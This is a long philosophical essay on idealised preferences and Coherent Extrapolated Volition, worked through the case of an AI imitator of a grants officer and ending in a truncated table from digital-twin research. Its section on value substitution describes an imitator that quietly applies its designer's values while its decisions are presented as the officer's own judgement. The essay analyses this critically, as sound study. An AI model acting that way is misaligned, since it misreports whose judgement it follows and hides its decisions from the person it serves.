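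The designer could show her everything, but would still have to choose the order and proportions. Ten letters from her own town and one from the other would not be a neutral selection. A more cautious designer could rely only on preferences she keeps however the facts are presented. This approach resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, and it also leaves close cases undecided.

### An ideal self who pities the real one

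Sobel also worried in 1994 that the ideal self, having known the best of every life, might see the actual self as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage. The ideal self might then conclude that the actual self would be better off dead.

The danger depends on the options being compared. Suppose the officer is choosing between two jobs, which would give her lives worth 50 and 40 on a scale where 0 is no better than death. Her ideal self is used to something far better and rates both lives 80 points lower, at −30 and −40. Her ideal self's advice about the jobs is still sound, because the first remains ten points ahead, but she would now rank death, at 0, above both lives.

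Railton's wording partly guards against this. The ideal self considers what she would want if she were about to become the officer, with the officer's tastes and abilities. Someone in that position has no reason to subtract 80 points for pleasures the officer will never miss. A real person might not manage to leave out the subtraction, but if the ideal self is only a calculation in an imitator, the designer could remove it from the code. To correct the ideal self in this way, the designer would need to know which of its reactions were prejudices and which were insights. For example, if the officer were in constant pain that she had learned to ignore, her ideal self might be right to rate her life lower than she does.

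### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch challenged the whole approach in *Why Idealize?* (2005) by comparing a person's desires to a watch. It makes sense to change a watch's failing battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a watch that works better will track the time more closely. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and there would be no reason to change the battery.

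Some philosophers think something is good for a person because the person would want it under the right conditions. On this view, desires don't track an independent truth, so they seem to be like the second watch. Enoch thinks this leaves these philosophers with a dilemma. If they use actual desires, they have a clear reason for their theory but must accept bad results, such as the doomed marriage. If they use idealised desires, the results improve, but their only reason for idealising seems to be that it gives the answers they already believed.

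One answer is that ordinary people idealise too. Before a big decision, we try to picture what each option would be like, and we trust our wishes more afterwards. According to Sobel, Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth about value. Enoch concedes that the answer works better for someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel notes that many defenders of idealising, including Brandt, Lewis and Railton, were proposing such a revision.

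Sobel's own reply is that there is an independent truth involved, but it is about the options, not their value. He compares it with finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would clean the person's palate between flavours and change the order, so that a trace of toothpaste didn't spoil the first one. The tester could do this without knowing which flavour ought to win. These precautions give the person a more accurate impression of each flavour. In the same way, information gives people an accurate impression of what a marriage or a career would be like, and a desire that depends on a false impression isn't really for the option as it is.

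He also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch assumes that a good will be alien to people unless it connects with what they want now. But nobody feels alienated by learning that they would love butter pecan ice cream, and it would be very odd to refuse to ask locals about restaurants because the answer might create new desires.

This reply seems right, and it gives a designer a good reason to find out what the officer would want after seeing what each grant does. But it supports less idealising than the four accounts include. She can have an accurate picture of the options without having a unified set of desires, which Smith's account requires, and without knowing facts that have no bearing on what the options are like. Sobel also accepts that the reply loses its force where nobody could have an accurate forecast, and his first-kiss argument suggests that this happens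 whenever the options are whole lives. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

### Many ideal selves

Suppose the officer agrees to spend time learning about the county and lets the facts change her mind. A visit to the poorest town would move her towards giving home-town groups no bonus, and an evening with the volunteers in her own town would move her towards giving them 12 points. Each experience moves her bonus halfway from its current value to that figure.

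If she visits the poor town first, her bonus falls from 8 to 4, then rises to 8 when she meets the volunteers. If she meets the volunteers first, it rises to 10, then falls to 5 when she visits the town. She has learned the same facts in both cases. But a home-town application worth 54 points on its other merits scores 62 in the first case and 59 in the second, so the imitator funds it in the first and refuses it in the second. Repeating the trips doesn't settle the bonus, which ends up swinging between about 4 and 8 for as long as she keeps travelling.

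The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has some sympathy with idealising, argues that this problem is general. A person's values are a tangle of habits, feelings and opinions that extra knowledge can change, and many different procedures could make them coherent. For example, a novel might contain no false statements and still turn most of its altruistic readers into egoists. People who have read it may regard it as an education, while people who haven't may regard it as brainwashing. No fact about the novel determines which description is correct, yet what the ideal self wants could depend on whether that self has read it.

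Carlsmith finds problems with each place a designer could look for the right procedure. The facts alone can rule out false beliefs, but they don't determine how much empathy an ideal self should have, or how far a neat principle should outweigh a strong intuition. The designer could also use the person's present views about how to reflect, but people are often torn about that too, and may be as wrong about good reflection as about anything else. The officer might think that a sensible person decides quickly and never revisits a decision. Following that view would leave most of her errors in place.

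The remaining option, relying on the person's idealised views about how to reflect, is circular because finding those views requires a procedure. Requiring that the person approve of the procedure after going through it is far too weak a test. If someone brainwashed the officer into caring only about rowing clubs, she would approve of the brainwashing, because she would think it had shown her how much rowing clubs matter. Adding another round of checking doesn't solve the problem either, since that round could be checked too. If ten copies of her spent a thousand years examining every step, a hundred copies could spend a million years examining the work of those ten.

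The most hopeful response is that the different ideal selves might agree. Railton offers some support for this, observing that people who come to share more beliefs tend to share more desires. Where the selves disagree, he accepts that several alternatives are equally good for the person. Partial agreement can also be useful. However long the officer travels, she will fund a home-town application worth 57 points on its other merits, because even a bonus of 4 brings it to 61. She will refuse one worth 50, because it reaches only 58 even with a bonus of 8. An imitator could decide those two cases and leave the ones in between to her.

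Carlsmith accepts that agreement of this kind counts for something. For example, few plausible versions of anyone would want to spend their life eating bricks. But he thinks that deciding which ideal self to follow is partly a choice, which no discovery about what the ideal selves want could replace. The ideal selves are possible advisors, and a person can reject them all. Someone who learned that every well-informed version of himself would be cruel could take that as a warning and try to become a different kind of person.

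Whoever makes that choice therefore has great power over the result. If the officer picks her own procedure for reflecting, the outcome is at least partly her doing. If the engineer picks it when building the imitator, the engineer has chosen which version of her will run the foundation, and may sincerely report that the imitator does what she would really want. Isaiah Berlin feared that governments would make this kind of claim, as a later section discusses. Proposals to work out what humanity as a whole would want also require someone to choose a procedure, and more people can disagree about that choice.

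### Correcting a model of someone's moral judgements

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues propose idealising on a smaller scale, by correcting particular faults in a model of how people make moral decisions. Their example is choosing who should receive a kidney, the kind of decision that Keswani and colleagues also studied. They would ask people which facts about patients should matter, fit a model to their choices, and then correct the model for ignorance, confusion and partiality. The corrected model is meant to give the judgements that people would make without those faults.

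Suppose the model for one participant gives a patient three points for each dependent child and one for each year on the waiting list, and subtracts six for past heavy drinking. One patient has two children, has waited three years and used to drink heavily, and so scores 6 + 3 − 6 = 3. The other has no children, has waited five years and never drank, and so scores 5. The model selects the second patient for the kidney.

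Now suppose that four of the six points come from a belief that former drinkers' new kidneys soon fail, and that this belief is false for these patients. Without those four points, the first patient scores 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 and gets the kidney. But researchers can infer only the total of six from the participant's choices, not the split between four and two. To find the split, they would have to present the same patients again, tell the participant that the kidney would last equally long in either patient, and see how much the penalty shrank. The remaining two points might reflect a view about what drinkers deserve, which that information wouldn't change. This procedure amounts to Brandt's test for one belief and one desire, and researchers could carry it out in an afternoon.

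Identifying confusion takes a different kind of evidence. The participant might count a long wait twice, once for its own sake and again as a sign that the patient is very ill, even though the file already describes how ill each patient is. A researcher could point this out and see whether the participant drops one of the counts. If the participant says the double weight was deliberate, it wasn't a confusion, or at least not one the participant can recognise.

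Correcting for partiality is easy to do in the model but hard to justify. The designer sets the weight on a feature such as the patient's religion or home town to zero, but the data don't show which features should be treated this way. The three points for each child also favour some patients over others, and a childless patient might call that partial. Someone has to make a moral judgment about which kinds of favour are acceptable. Most people would probably agree that a surgeon allocating kidneys shouldn't favour neighbours, because a public hospital owes all its patients the same treatment. A small foundation may not owe every town in the county the same treatment, so the officer could accept this rule for surgeons and reject it for herself.

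Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose an artificial moral advisor that would keep the person more closely involved. The software would take a person's own principles, gather the relevant facts, and recommend what those principles favour. They modelled it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, but the advisor could recommend different actions to different users because it starts from each user's principles. Users could still ignore its advice.

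This arrangement requires people to state principles they may never have put into words, and it requires the software to distinguish those principles from biases. The officer could enter "look after the town I know" as a principle. A consistent advisor would then apply it to every home-town group, including any she dislikes, and would warn her when a grant cost the rest of the county more than she had realised. The advisor would be of no use to her if the engineer had already decided that a disinterested person can't favour her home town.

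## Extrapolated volition

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, had thought longer and had grown in ways they endorse. It starts from the actual person, rather than from a list of qualities such as full information and perfect rationality, as the ideal selves of the last section do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, should act on what humanity as a whole would want under the same conditions. He called the idea provisional and said he might drop it within a year.

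### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains volition with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition is for box B.

He gives four accounts of what goes wrong if a helper who knows the diamond is in box B hands over box A. Fred will be disappointed. He will later wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and named box A only because he guessed it was there. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have named box B. All four accounts favour box B here, but they can disagree. A drug that made Fred delighted with an empty box would prevent the disappointment and the regret, but he still wouldn't have the diamond.

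Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what program Fred would want a superintelligence to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds would write different programs. Today's Fred might not recognise any of those later selves. But his present wishes already rule out some programs, such as one that would turn the solar system into paperclips.

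### What each clause changes

Yudkowsky's definition asks what people would wish under four conditions, which make different kinds of improvement.

If people "knew more", they would drop false beliefs, as Fred does when he learns where the diamond is. The grants officer would stop refusing the rowing club, but her aims would stay the same.

A person who "thought faster" would pursue their aims with more skill. Suppose someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would prefer a simpler method using three ropes and a teddy bear. More thinking can also change a person's aims. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes someone who wants revenge on a rival family but would give up that aim after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.

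Yudkowsky's condition that people "were more the people we wished we were" means that some of their wishes would overrule others. In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That hope would grow stronger over the years, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. For the officer, this condition could remove the home-town bonus or raise it, depending on whether she wishes she were more impartial or more loyal.

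If people "had grown up farther together", they would change through each other's company. Yudkowsky doesn't want to know what Fred would become alone in a padded cell. The officer might spend years arguing with youth workers from the far end of the county, and both sides might change. Changes of this kind are harder to call improvements than the others because they don't correct a particular error. Company can also make people worse, and Yudkowsky allows the process to leave out influences that people would not want counted, such as the most appealing trash television.

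The proposal adds this kind of growth, among other things, to idealised preference. Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 point out that an extrapolated person is only what the actual person would become after certain changes, and so need not be ideal in any respect.

The proposal also requires the extrapolation to follow people's own wishes about how it is done. The AI first works out which of Fred's desires he would want it to take into account, and then what his volition favours. Yudkowsky calls his proposal an initial dynamic, meaning a first procedure for finding out what procedure people would prefer. He accepts that they might prefer one that does not extrapolate anyone's volition, which would then replace his.

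### How far to trust an extrapolation

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far an extrapolation can be relied on. Spread is uncertainty about what the person would want, such as a 30% chance that they would want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is conflict within the person, such as when they wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

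At a short distance, the person would readily accept the result once it was explained, as the officer would about the rowing club. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. For example, the officer might give up her home-town bonus after years of work across the county. At a long distance, the person would find the result incomprehensible.

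Yudkowsky would let people extrapolate each other's volition only a short distance, because they do it badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence needs a different rule, because a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would not be helping him. An imitator that awards grants seems closer to the friend than to the genie, because it may extrapolate badly, its mistakes are rarely fatal, and the officer is there to object.

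Greater distance and spread should reduce the weight the superintelligence gives to warnings much more slowly than the weight it gives to instructions to do something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the problem, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

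In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith gives a harder case, in which a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy wants a world of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and can't explain why. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but this other self tells him that would be a terrible mistake. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the other self might be able to veto the puppies but not order the mirrors. This keeps a person from being given a world they can't understand, but it could also let an adviser they can't understand forbid something they have good reason to want.

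### Extrapolating one person

People often extrapolate a single person's volition in ordinary life. In Arbital's example, a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator contains only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade because you expect your friend would want it. In a comment on the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might do something similar. The AI would model how the person decides, replace the beliefs in the model with its own better information, and run the model again. Someone about to drink bleach by mistake would get water, just as Williams's petrol drinker would get gin.

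This works only if the AI can separate what the person believes from what they value, and it cannot do that from behaviour alone. Yudkowsky imagines giving the AI a detailed picture of the person's brain, but someone would still have to interpret it, as with the poker player Alice.

Language models offer a tempting shortcut, since a user can ask for what they would have wanted. One commenter on *Alignment*, a post about this idea, recognised it as the one-person version of Yudkowsky's proposal. The comments also describe a problem with models that only predict text. Nobody has yet built a working fusion power plant, so any blueprints for one online are fictional or wrong, and a good predictor would produce more of the same. If the officer asked such a model for her wiser self's verdict, it might give her what people tend to write about wise grants officers.

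Even a perfect model would face the problem that a person's wishes keep changing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events by the preferences the person has at a final time, T, and acknowledges that the judgment depends on T. The officer might approve of losing her home-town bonus after a year of visiting other towns, but regret it ten years later, after retiring in her home town.

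Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest simulating versions of the person from several starting times and along several paths of development, then letting them vote and trade in a parliament. They accept that this parliament may not adequately define what is good for someone, but an AI could still use it as evidence of what the person values. The result depends on which versions are included. If most of the simulated paths drove the officer mad, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad.

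### Extrapolating everybody

Under the collective version, an AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is why Yudkowsky calls this version coherent. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but they would disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

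Strong and settled wishes count for more than weak and muddled ones, so agreement is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suppose we add up wishes by strength. If 60 people in a hundred favour a plan with a strength of 1 each, and ten oppose it with a strength of 7 each, the opposition wins by 70 to 60. He also wants agreement to be easier to block than to create.

One could avoid this weighing by giving each person a separate AI that followed that person's volition. Yudkowsky replies that the programmers would first have to decide who counts as an individual and what individuals may do to each other, and nobody could later correct their answers. A collective volition could choose to split into individual ones, but he thinks the reverse is impossible, so he starts with the collective.

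The collective version still needs rules about whom to include. Arbital argues for including everyone now alive, because it is a simple group that people could agree on in advance. It adds that these people's extrapolated wishes could later bring in animals or the dead. A reader replies on the page that people could equally argue for counting everyone who has ever lived, or for weighting people by their present influence. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

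### Why programmers should not choose the goal

Yudkowsky's main reason for the proposal is that the people who happen to build a superintelligence have no special right to decide humanity's future. Their values could also be badly wrong. According to Arbital, if the ancient Greeks had built their values into a superintelligence, it might have arranged glorious deaths in battle forever. Yudkowsky expects later generations to find some of our ordinary practices as shocking as we find segregated buses.

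A short list of good principles wouldn't solve this. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a machine that served only ten of them would override the rest. For example, it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. Extrapolated volition draws on all of human psychology, so it can include values nobody thought to write down. If people would come to reject the whole arrangement, an AI following their extrapolated volition would replace itself or shut down.

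Yudkowsky also hopes that rival groups could accept the proposal without fighting over whose values to install. He imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who fear making a mistake that would ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. The American would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that he could accept and that they would follow themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate everyone's wishes, including his own.

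Arbital presents extrapolated volition as an ideal goal for people who are already extremely confident they can make a superintelligence pursue a complicated target. It says this goal is far too hard for a first advanced AI, because such a system would act on its own without a fixed end point, its goal would refer to itself, and even "know more" is hard to define without relying on values. It recommends giving the first system a limited task, and says people might agree in advance to attempt extrapolated volition afterwards.

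Developers would also need to decide whether to check the result of the extrapolation before acting on it. Yudkowsky considers a Last Judge, one person who looks at the predicted future and answers only yes or no. The judge might prevent a disaster, but might also reject moral progress. For example, Yudkowsky suspects that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

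### Different routes, different results

Carlsmith's worry about the order of experiences applies fully to a process of growth. In the last section, the same two visits left the officer with a bonus of 8 or 5 points, depending on which came first. Ten experiences can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

Yudkowsky would treat the different results as spread. An AI should work out the range of results and leave options open where they differ, rather than pick one history and call its result the person's true volition. This answers the objection that the choice of route is arbitrary, but it leaves more questions undecided and works only for questions that can wait. If the foundation must spend its last £8,000 by Friday and the imitator declines to choose between two youth clubs, neither club gets the money.

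He also expects a population to be more predictable than one person. He writes that an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. If each person independently had an 80% chance of coming to agree, about 2,700 people would be enough for that level of confidence. But people who grow up together aren't independent. If everyone read the same persuasive book, agreement might reach 95% if they read it early but 30% if they read it late. Adding more people wouldn't narrow that range, because the timing would affect all of them.

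### Whether people would agree

Yudkowsky expects some agreement because the four conditions reduce common causes of disagreement, such as having different facts, reasoning badly and acting on unwanted impulses. He also argues that when everyone's wishes are added together, hatred cancels out and goodwill remains. Suppose two hostile groups have ten members each, and every member wants one unit of good for their own group and one unit of harm for the other. These wishes total zero for each group, so two outsiders who wish both groups well would decide the result.

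The two sides cancel out only if they are equal in size. With 15 members on one side and five on the other, the totals are +10 and −10, and the two outsiders change them only to +12 and −8. Yudkowsky concedes that a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to deprive the other 20% of any say. He still refuses to add a bill of rights, because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. *Position* (2026), by contrast, would set minimum standards that no extrapolated wish could override. Arbital suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors approve or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had the power.

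Giving strong wishes more weight can also backfire. In one version of the parliament, the delegates bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rewards cruelty. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, while the best outcome under anyone else is worth +1. For the other 99%, failing to agree then has an expected value of at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to hand over all the resources in return for a promise of no harm, which is worth 0. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted this objection and added that ordinary humans probably shouldn't try to build the system anyway.

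Having plenty of resources might make agreement easier. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) suggests that groups which disagree could then live side by side. If the foundation had £16,000, it could fund both youth clubs. But the reader who questioned Arbital's rules for inclusion notes that many people care about what happens in the rest of the world. Someone who thinks nobody should own slaves will not be satisfied with a separate territory without slavery if it continues elsewhere.

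People might still reach agreement even if few outcomes are good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because designers aimed at flight. Reflection could similarly lead people to agree if it has a target of that kind. Engineers can see whether an aircraft flies, but if there are no moral facts independent of what people value, there is no similar test of whether reflection has succeeded. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that in this case different ways of reflecting would probably lead to different conclusions. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters might disagree about which exact experience is best.

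### Correcting the wish to grow

The third condition lets a model follow who a person wishes to be over who they are, but that wish may also be mistaken. Carlsmith asks why a desire about one's desires should take priority over the desires themselves. In his example, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, though perhaps only because it is kinder. Suppose the officer's loyalty to her town comes from twenty years of knowing its people, while her wish to be impartial comes from a management course. Putting the wish first would discard her loyalty, which may be the better of the two.

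Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by extrapolating the wish too. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one, and he still wishes to be free of hatred after he learns that there are no such beings. The officer might no longer wish to be impartial after a closer look at the course.

Defining wisdom as what people would think it was if they were wiser is circular, so Yudkowsky starts with knowledge and speed of thought. The AI asks what definition of wisdom a person would choose with more of both, applies that definition, and asks again. Each round moves the result further from the actual person. Armstrong, in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, objects that the end point is judged only by its own standards, so a cruel result could be as stable as a kind one, like the brainwashed officer's devotion to rowing clubs.

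### What becoming wiser is

Alex Flint, in *coherent extrapolated dreaming*, argues that the proposal lacks a theory of what in a person can become wiser. He considers extrapolating a robot vacuum cleaner. With a floor plan of the whole Earth and a faster planner, it would clean more floors but never question whether cleaning matters. People sometimes change their aims as they come to understand their place in the world, and nobody has explained what makes this possible.

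The same gap appears in the choice of what to model. Flint imagines extrapolating a table of how often each word follows another in someone's tweets. The table contains too little of the person for even a sophisticated extrapolation to produce wisdom. The officer's ten years of scores and decisions may also contain too little of her. A designer could give a model of those records more facts and more time to think, and end up with a very well-informed grant scorer that lacked whatever would lead her to rethink her job.

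A simulated life could also teach the wrong lessons. If researchers who believed in astrology built the simulation, the planets in it would really govern people's fates, and the people who grew up there would reasonably believe in astrology.

Arbital suggests first building an AI that works out what its instructions mean, and then telling it to extrapolate volition. Flint replies that if the designers have no clear idea of what growth in wisdom is, the AI won't find one behind their instruction. A commenter defends the indirect approach because people know something about how to learn values even when they can't list them, and because writing down the right answer would be like installing a dictator. The two positions are compatible, because asking a better-placed judge can help, but somebody still has to recognise one. This is easy if the judge has only read the charity register, but much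 harder if it has lived for a thousand simulated years.

### Doing without a common destination

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the search for a hidden goal that all people share. In their view, extrapolated volition treats humanity's moral disagreements as products of misunderstanding, too little thought or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They think norms, courts and legislatures hold societies together despite deep disagreements by managing conflict. They would therefore study how groups with different moralities live together, and how to keep people who lose a decision engaged in society.

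Their criticism is fair to the hope behind the proposal but not to all of its details. They read the al-Qaeda story as one in which the two sides discover that they share a single volition. In Yudkowsky's text, the two sides agree only on a procedure, which the terrorists still expect to lead everyone to Islam. He also allows that humanity may want nothing coherent, in which case the attempt should fail safely. Still, an AI that acts only on agreement is little help when people disagree but need a decision, and institutions exist largely for those cases. The officer and the engineer may never agree on what the home-town bonus is worth, but the foundation's trustees can vote on it and review the vote next year.

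In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) treat Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner of their own, which is to build AI that actively helps people flourish. They set nearer-term aims for the development and use of AI systems, and do not assume that human flourishing has one coherent end point. Users would choose whether a system simply follows instructions or helps them live up to longer-term goals they have set for themselves. The officer could ask her imitator to remind her in April of her January plans, and change the arrangement if she found the reminders made her a worse judge of the people in front of her.

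## How a designer's values replace the person's

The grants officer would fund the local application that deserves 55 points on its other merits, because she adds eight points for her own town. The imitator refuses it, and the letter to the applicants says the decision follows the officer's judgement. If the eight points are missing because the engineer thinks all towns should count equally, this is value substitution, which means replacing a person's values with the designer's while presenting the result as the person's own.

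Both parts of the definition matter. The engineer could openly disagree with the officer by telling her he thinks the bonus is wrong and trying to talk her out of it, which leaves the decision with her. He could also openly refuse by building an imitator that ignores the town and disclosing this in its letters. That overrides her and may be wrong, but she, the applicants and the trustees all know whose decision it was and whom to complain to.

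Honest error is harder to distinguish from substitution because both can produce the same scores. A designer who misreads her files may also remove the eight points and call the result hers. His response when she complains shows the difference. If he restores the points once she explains that she meant them, he was trying to find out what she wants. But if he treats her explanation as more evidence of the bias he removed, nothing she says can count against his version of her, even if he sincerely believes that she is impartial at heart.

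### Where the eight points can go

We cannot tell mistakes from preferences by behaviour alone, so any imitator designed to depart from the record reflects some of its designer's judgement. The designer makes these judgements at several points, most of which look technical, and the home-town bonus can be lost at any of them without anyone deciding to remove it.

Her bonus for local groups can be lost when features are removed from the data. Suppose a data team strips addresses from the files to protect applicants' privacy, so the imitator can't tell which groups are local. If 40% of applications come from her town and are otherwise like the rest, a model fitted to her scores spreads the bonus over everyone, adding 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points to each application. A local application worth 55 without the bonus now scores 58.2 and fails, although she would have given it 63. A distant one worth 57 scores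 60.2 and passes, although she would have refused it. The average score is still correct, so checking averages won't reveal the problem.

An engineer who keeps the addresses may consult a published list of biases, find favouritism towards one's own group on it, and set the weight on the town to zero. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that such lists depend on what researchers currently know and may omit important biases. A list can also include something that the person being imitated values. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that calling something a bias presupposes a standard, which might be equal treatment, need or the repair of past wrongs. He adds that a language model which always appeals to equality and inclusion may be expressing one moral tradition, perhaps the professional norms of universities and technology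 companies. Anyone who calls its answers unbiased treats that tradition as neutral, and so expects only departures from it, such as loyalty to a town, to be justified.

The people who rank the attempts can also reduce the bonus. Suppose the officer has time to compare only 50 pairs of applications, so the engineer hires raters to compare another 950 and asks them to pick the fairer decision. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, raters usually judge whether an output meets a criterion, such as helpfulness, rather than report what they would want for themselves. The engineer's choice of criterion therefore matters as much as the raters' opinions. None of the raters lives in the officer's town, and none gives local groups a bonus. If training in effect averages everyone's bonus, weighted by the number of comparisons, the imitator gives local groups a bonus of (50/1,000) × 8 = 0.4 points.

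If the engineer tries idealisation instead, he might ask a language model what the officer would decide if she were well informed, calm and fair-minded. Being well informed and calm doesn't determine what bonus she would choose. But if the model interprets fairness as treating all towns alike, it will return a bonus of zero, even though the engineer may not have been thinking about towns when he added "fair-minded".

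The engineer also has to decide when reflection is finished. Suppose a simulation of the officer thinking things over gives a bonus of 8, 6, 9, 7 and then 2 points in successive rounds. The engineer expects thoughtful people to end up near zero, so he treats the higher figures as unfinished reflection and stops at 2. He reports this as the officer's considered view, though another round might have returned 7. Carlsmith points out that a person has many possible idealised selves, so a designer who stops when the answer seems sensible will often find one who agrees with him.

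### Berlin and the "real" self

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the classic warning about this kind of reasoning in his 1958 Oxford lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He distinguished negative liberty, which is freedom from interference by others, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the difference with a driver who is rushing to buy cigarettes and will probably miss a train because of it. Nobody is stopping her from going wherever she likes, but she longs to be rid of the craving and feels that it controls her.

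Berlin thought that the idea of self-mastery had helped tyrants to justify themselves. The reasoning he attacks runs roughly as follows.

1. To be free is to be one's own master.
2. Cravings and fears can master a person from within, just as other people can from outside.
3. The part of a person that reasons and plans is therefore the "real" self, and the cravings belong to a lower one.
4. Wiser people may know what someone's real self wants better than that person does.
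5. Whatever the real self wants, the person has already chosen, even while objecting to it.
6. Forcing the person to do it is therefore not coercion.

Berlin agrees that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. Even John Stuart Mill, a defender of individual liberty, would hold back a man about to step onto a collapsing bridge, since the man cannot wish to fall into the water. Berlin mainly objects to premise 5, which treats what someone would choose if they were different as what they choose now. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation". A ruler who accepts it can dismiss every protest as not coming from the person's real self.

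Berlin also explains that rulers trust themselves to speak for other people's real selves because they assume the aims of all rational people fit into a single pattern. A lawmaker who believes this need only consult his own reason, and can conclude that anyone who disagrees is being irrational. Berlin doubts this assumption. He thinks that even a kind lawmaker's rule insults people, because they want others to recognise them as running their own lives for purposes that may be neither rational nor benevolent.

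This argument does not rule out every form of idealisation. It allows correcting the officer's belief about the rowing club, which is like stopping the man at the bridge. It is also compatible with Railton's theory, which concerns what is good for a person, because Berlin explicitly separates knowing what is good for someone from claiming that they have chosen it. Working out what a fully informed officer would advise gives a designer a reason to tell the real officer, but no right to sign grants in her name.

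Smith's original account lets a designer's values replace the person's more easily, because it requires people's ideal wishes to converge. The engineer could therefore discover the officer's ideal wishes by examining his own. Extrapolated volition carries the same risk when its result is far from what the person actually wants. Saying that Fred's "volition" favours something he would find incomprehensible makes it easy to forget that Fred doesn't want it. Yudkowsky himself told people not to extrapolate each other that far.

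The philosopher John Christman tries to avoid the problem by considering how a desire formed and ignoring its content. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a Muslim woman follows her community's fundamentalist doctrines. On Christman's account, she is free if she knew of other reasonable options, could have taken them, and weighed them rationally. She is unfree if indoctrination or deceit produced her desire to conform, but forcing her to live differently would never make her freer. A designer could likewise ask whether a former director pressed the officer into favouring her town, without judging the loyalty itself. But somebody still has to decide which options are reasonable, and according to the encyclopedia, practices and institutions can impose an ideal of the self unintentionally.

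Berlin presents the slide from self-mastery to coercion as historically and psychologically understandable, and doesn't claim that each step follows logically from the last. An engineer with a grant-scoring model can't force anyone to comply, but he may not need to. In a 1962 interview reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin observes that people who equate freedom with self-government may not mind how much others control them, provided the controllers represent them or understand their interests. The officer gave the imitator her job on that understanding. She no longer reads the applications, so she may never learn which ones lost their eight points, and the engineer never has to overrule her.

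### Copies that drift towards the model

Research on digital twins provides some evidence that designers can shift a person's values without trying. A digital twin is a language model that receives information about one person and answers questions as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, beliefs, abilities and economic choices. They then ran 19 new preregistered studies with 1,784 people, asked the twins the same questions, and compared the twins' answers with the people's on 164 outcomes.

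The two main measures were accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale of 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
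|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
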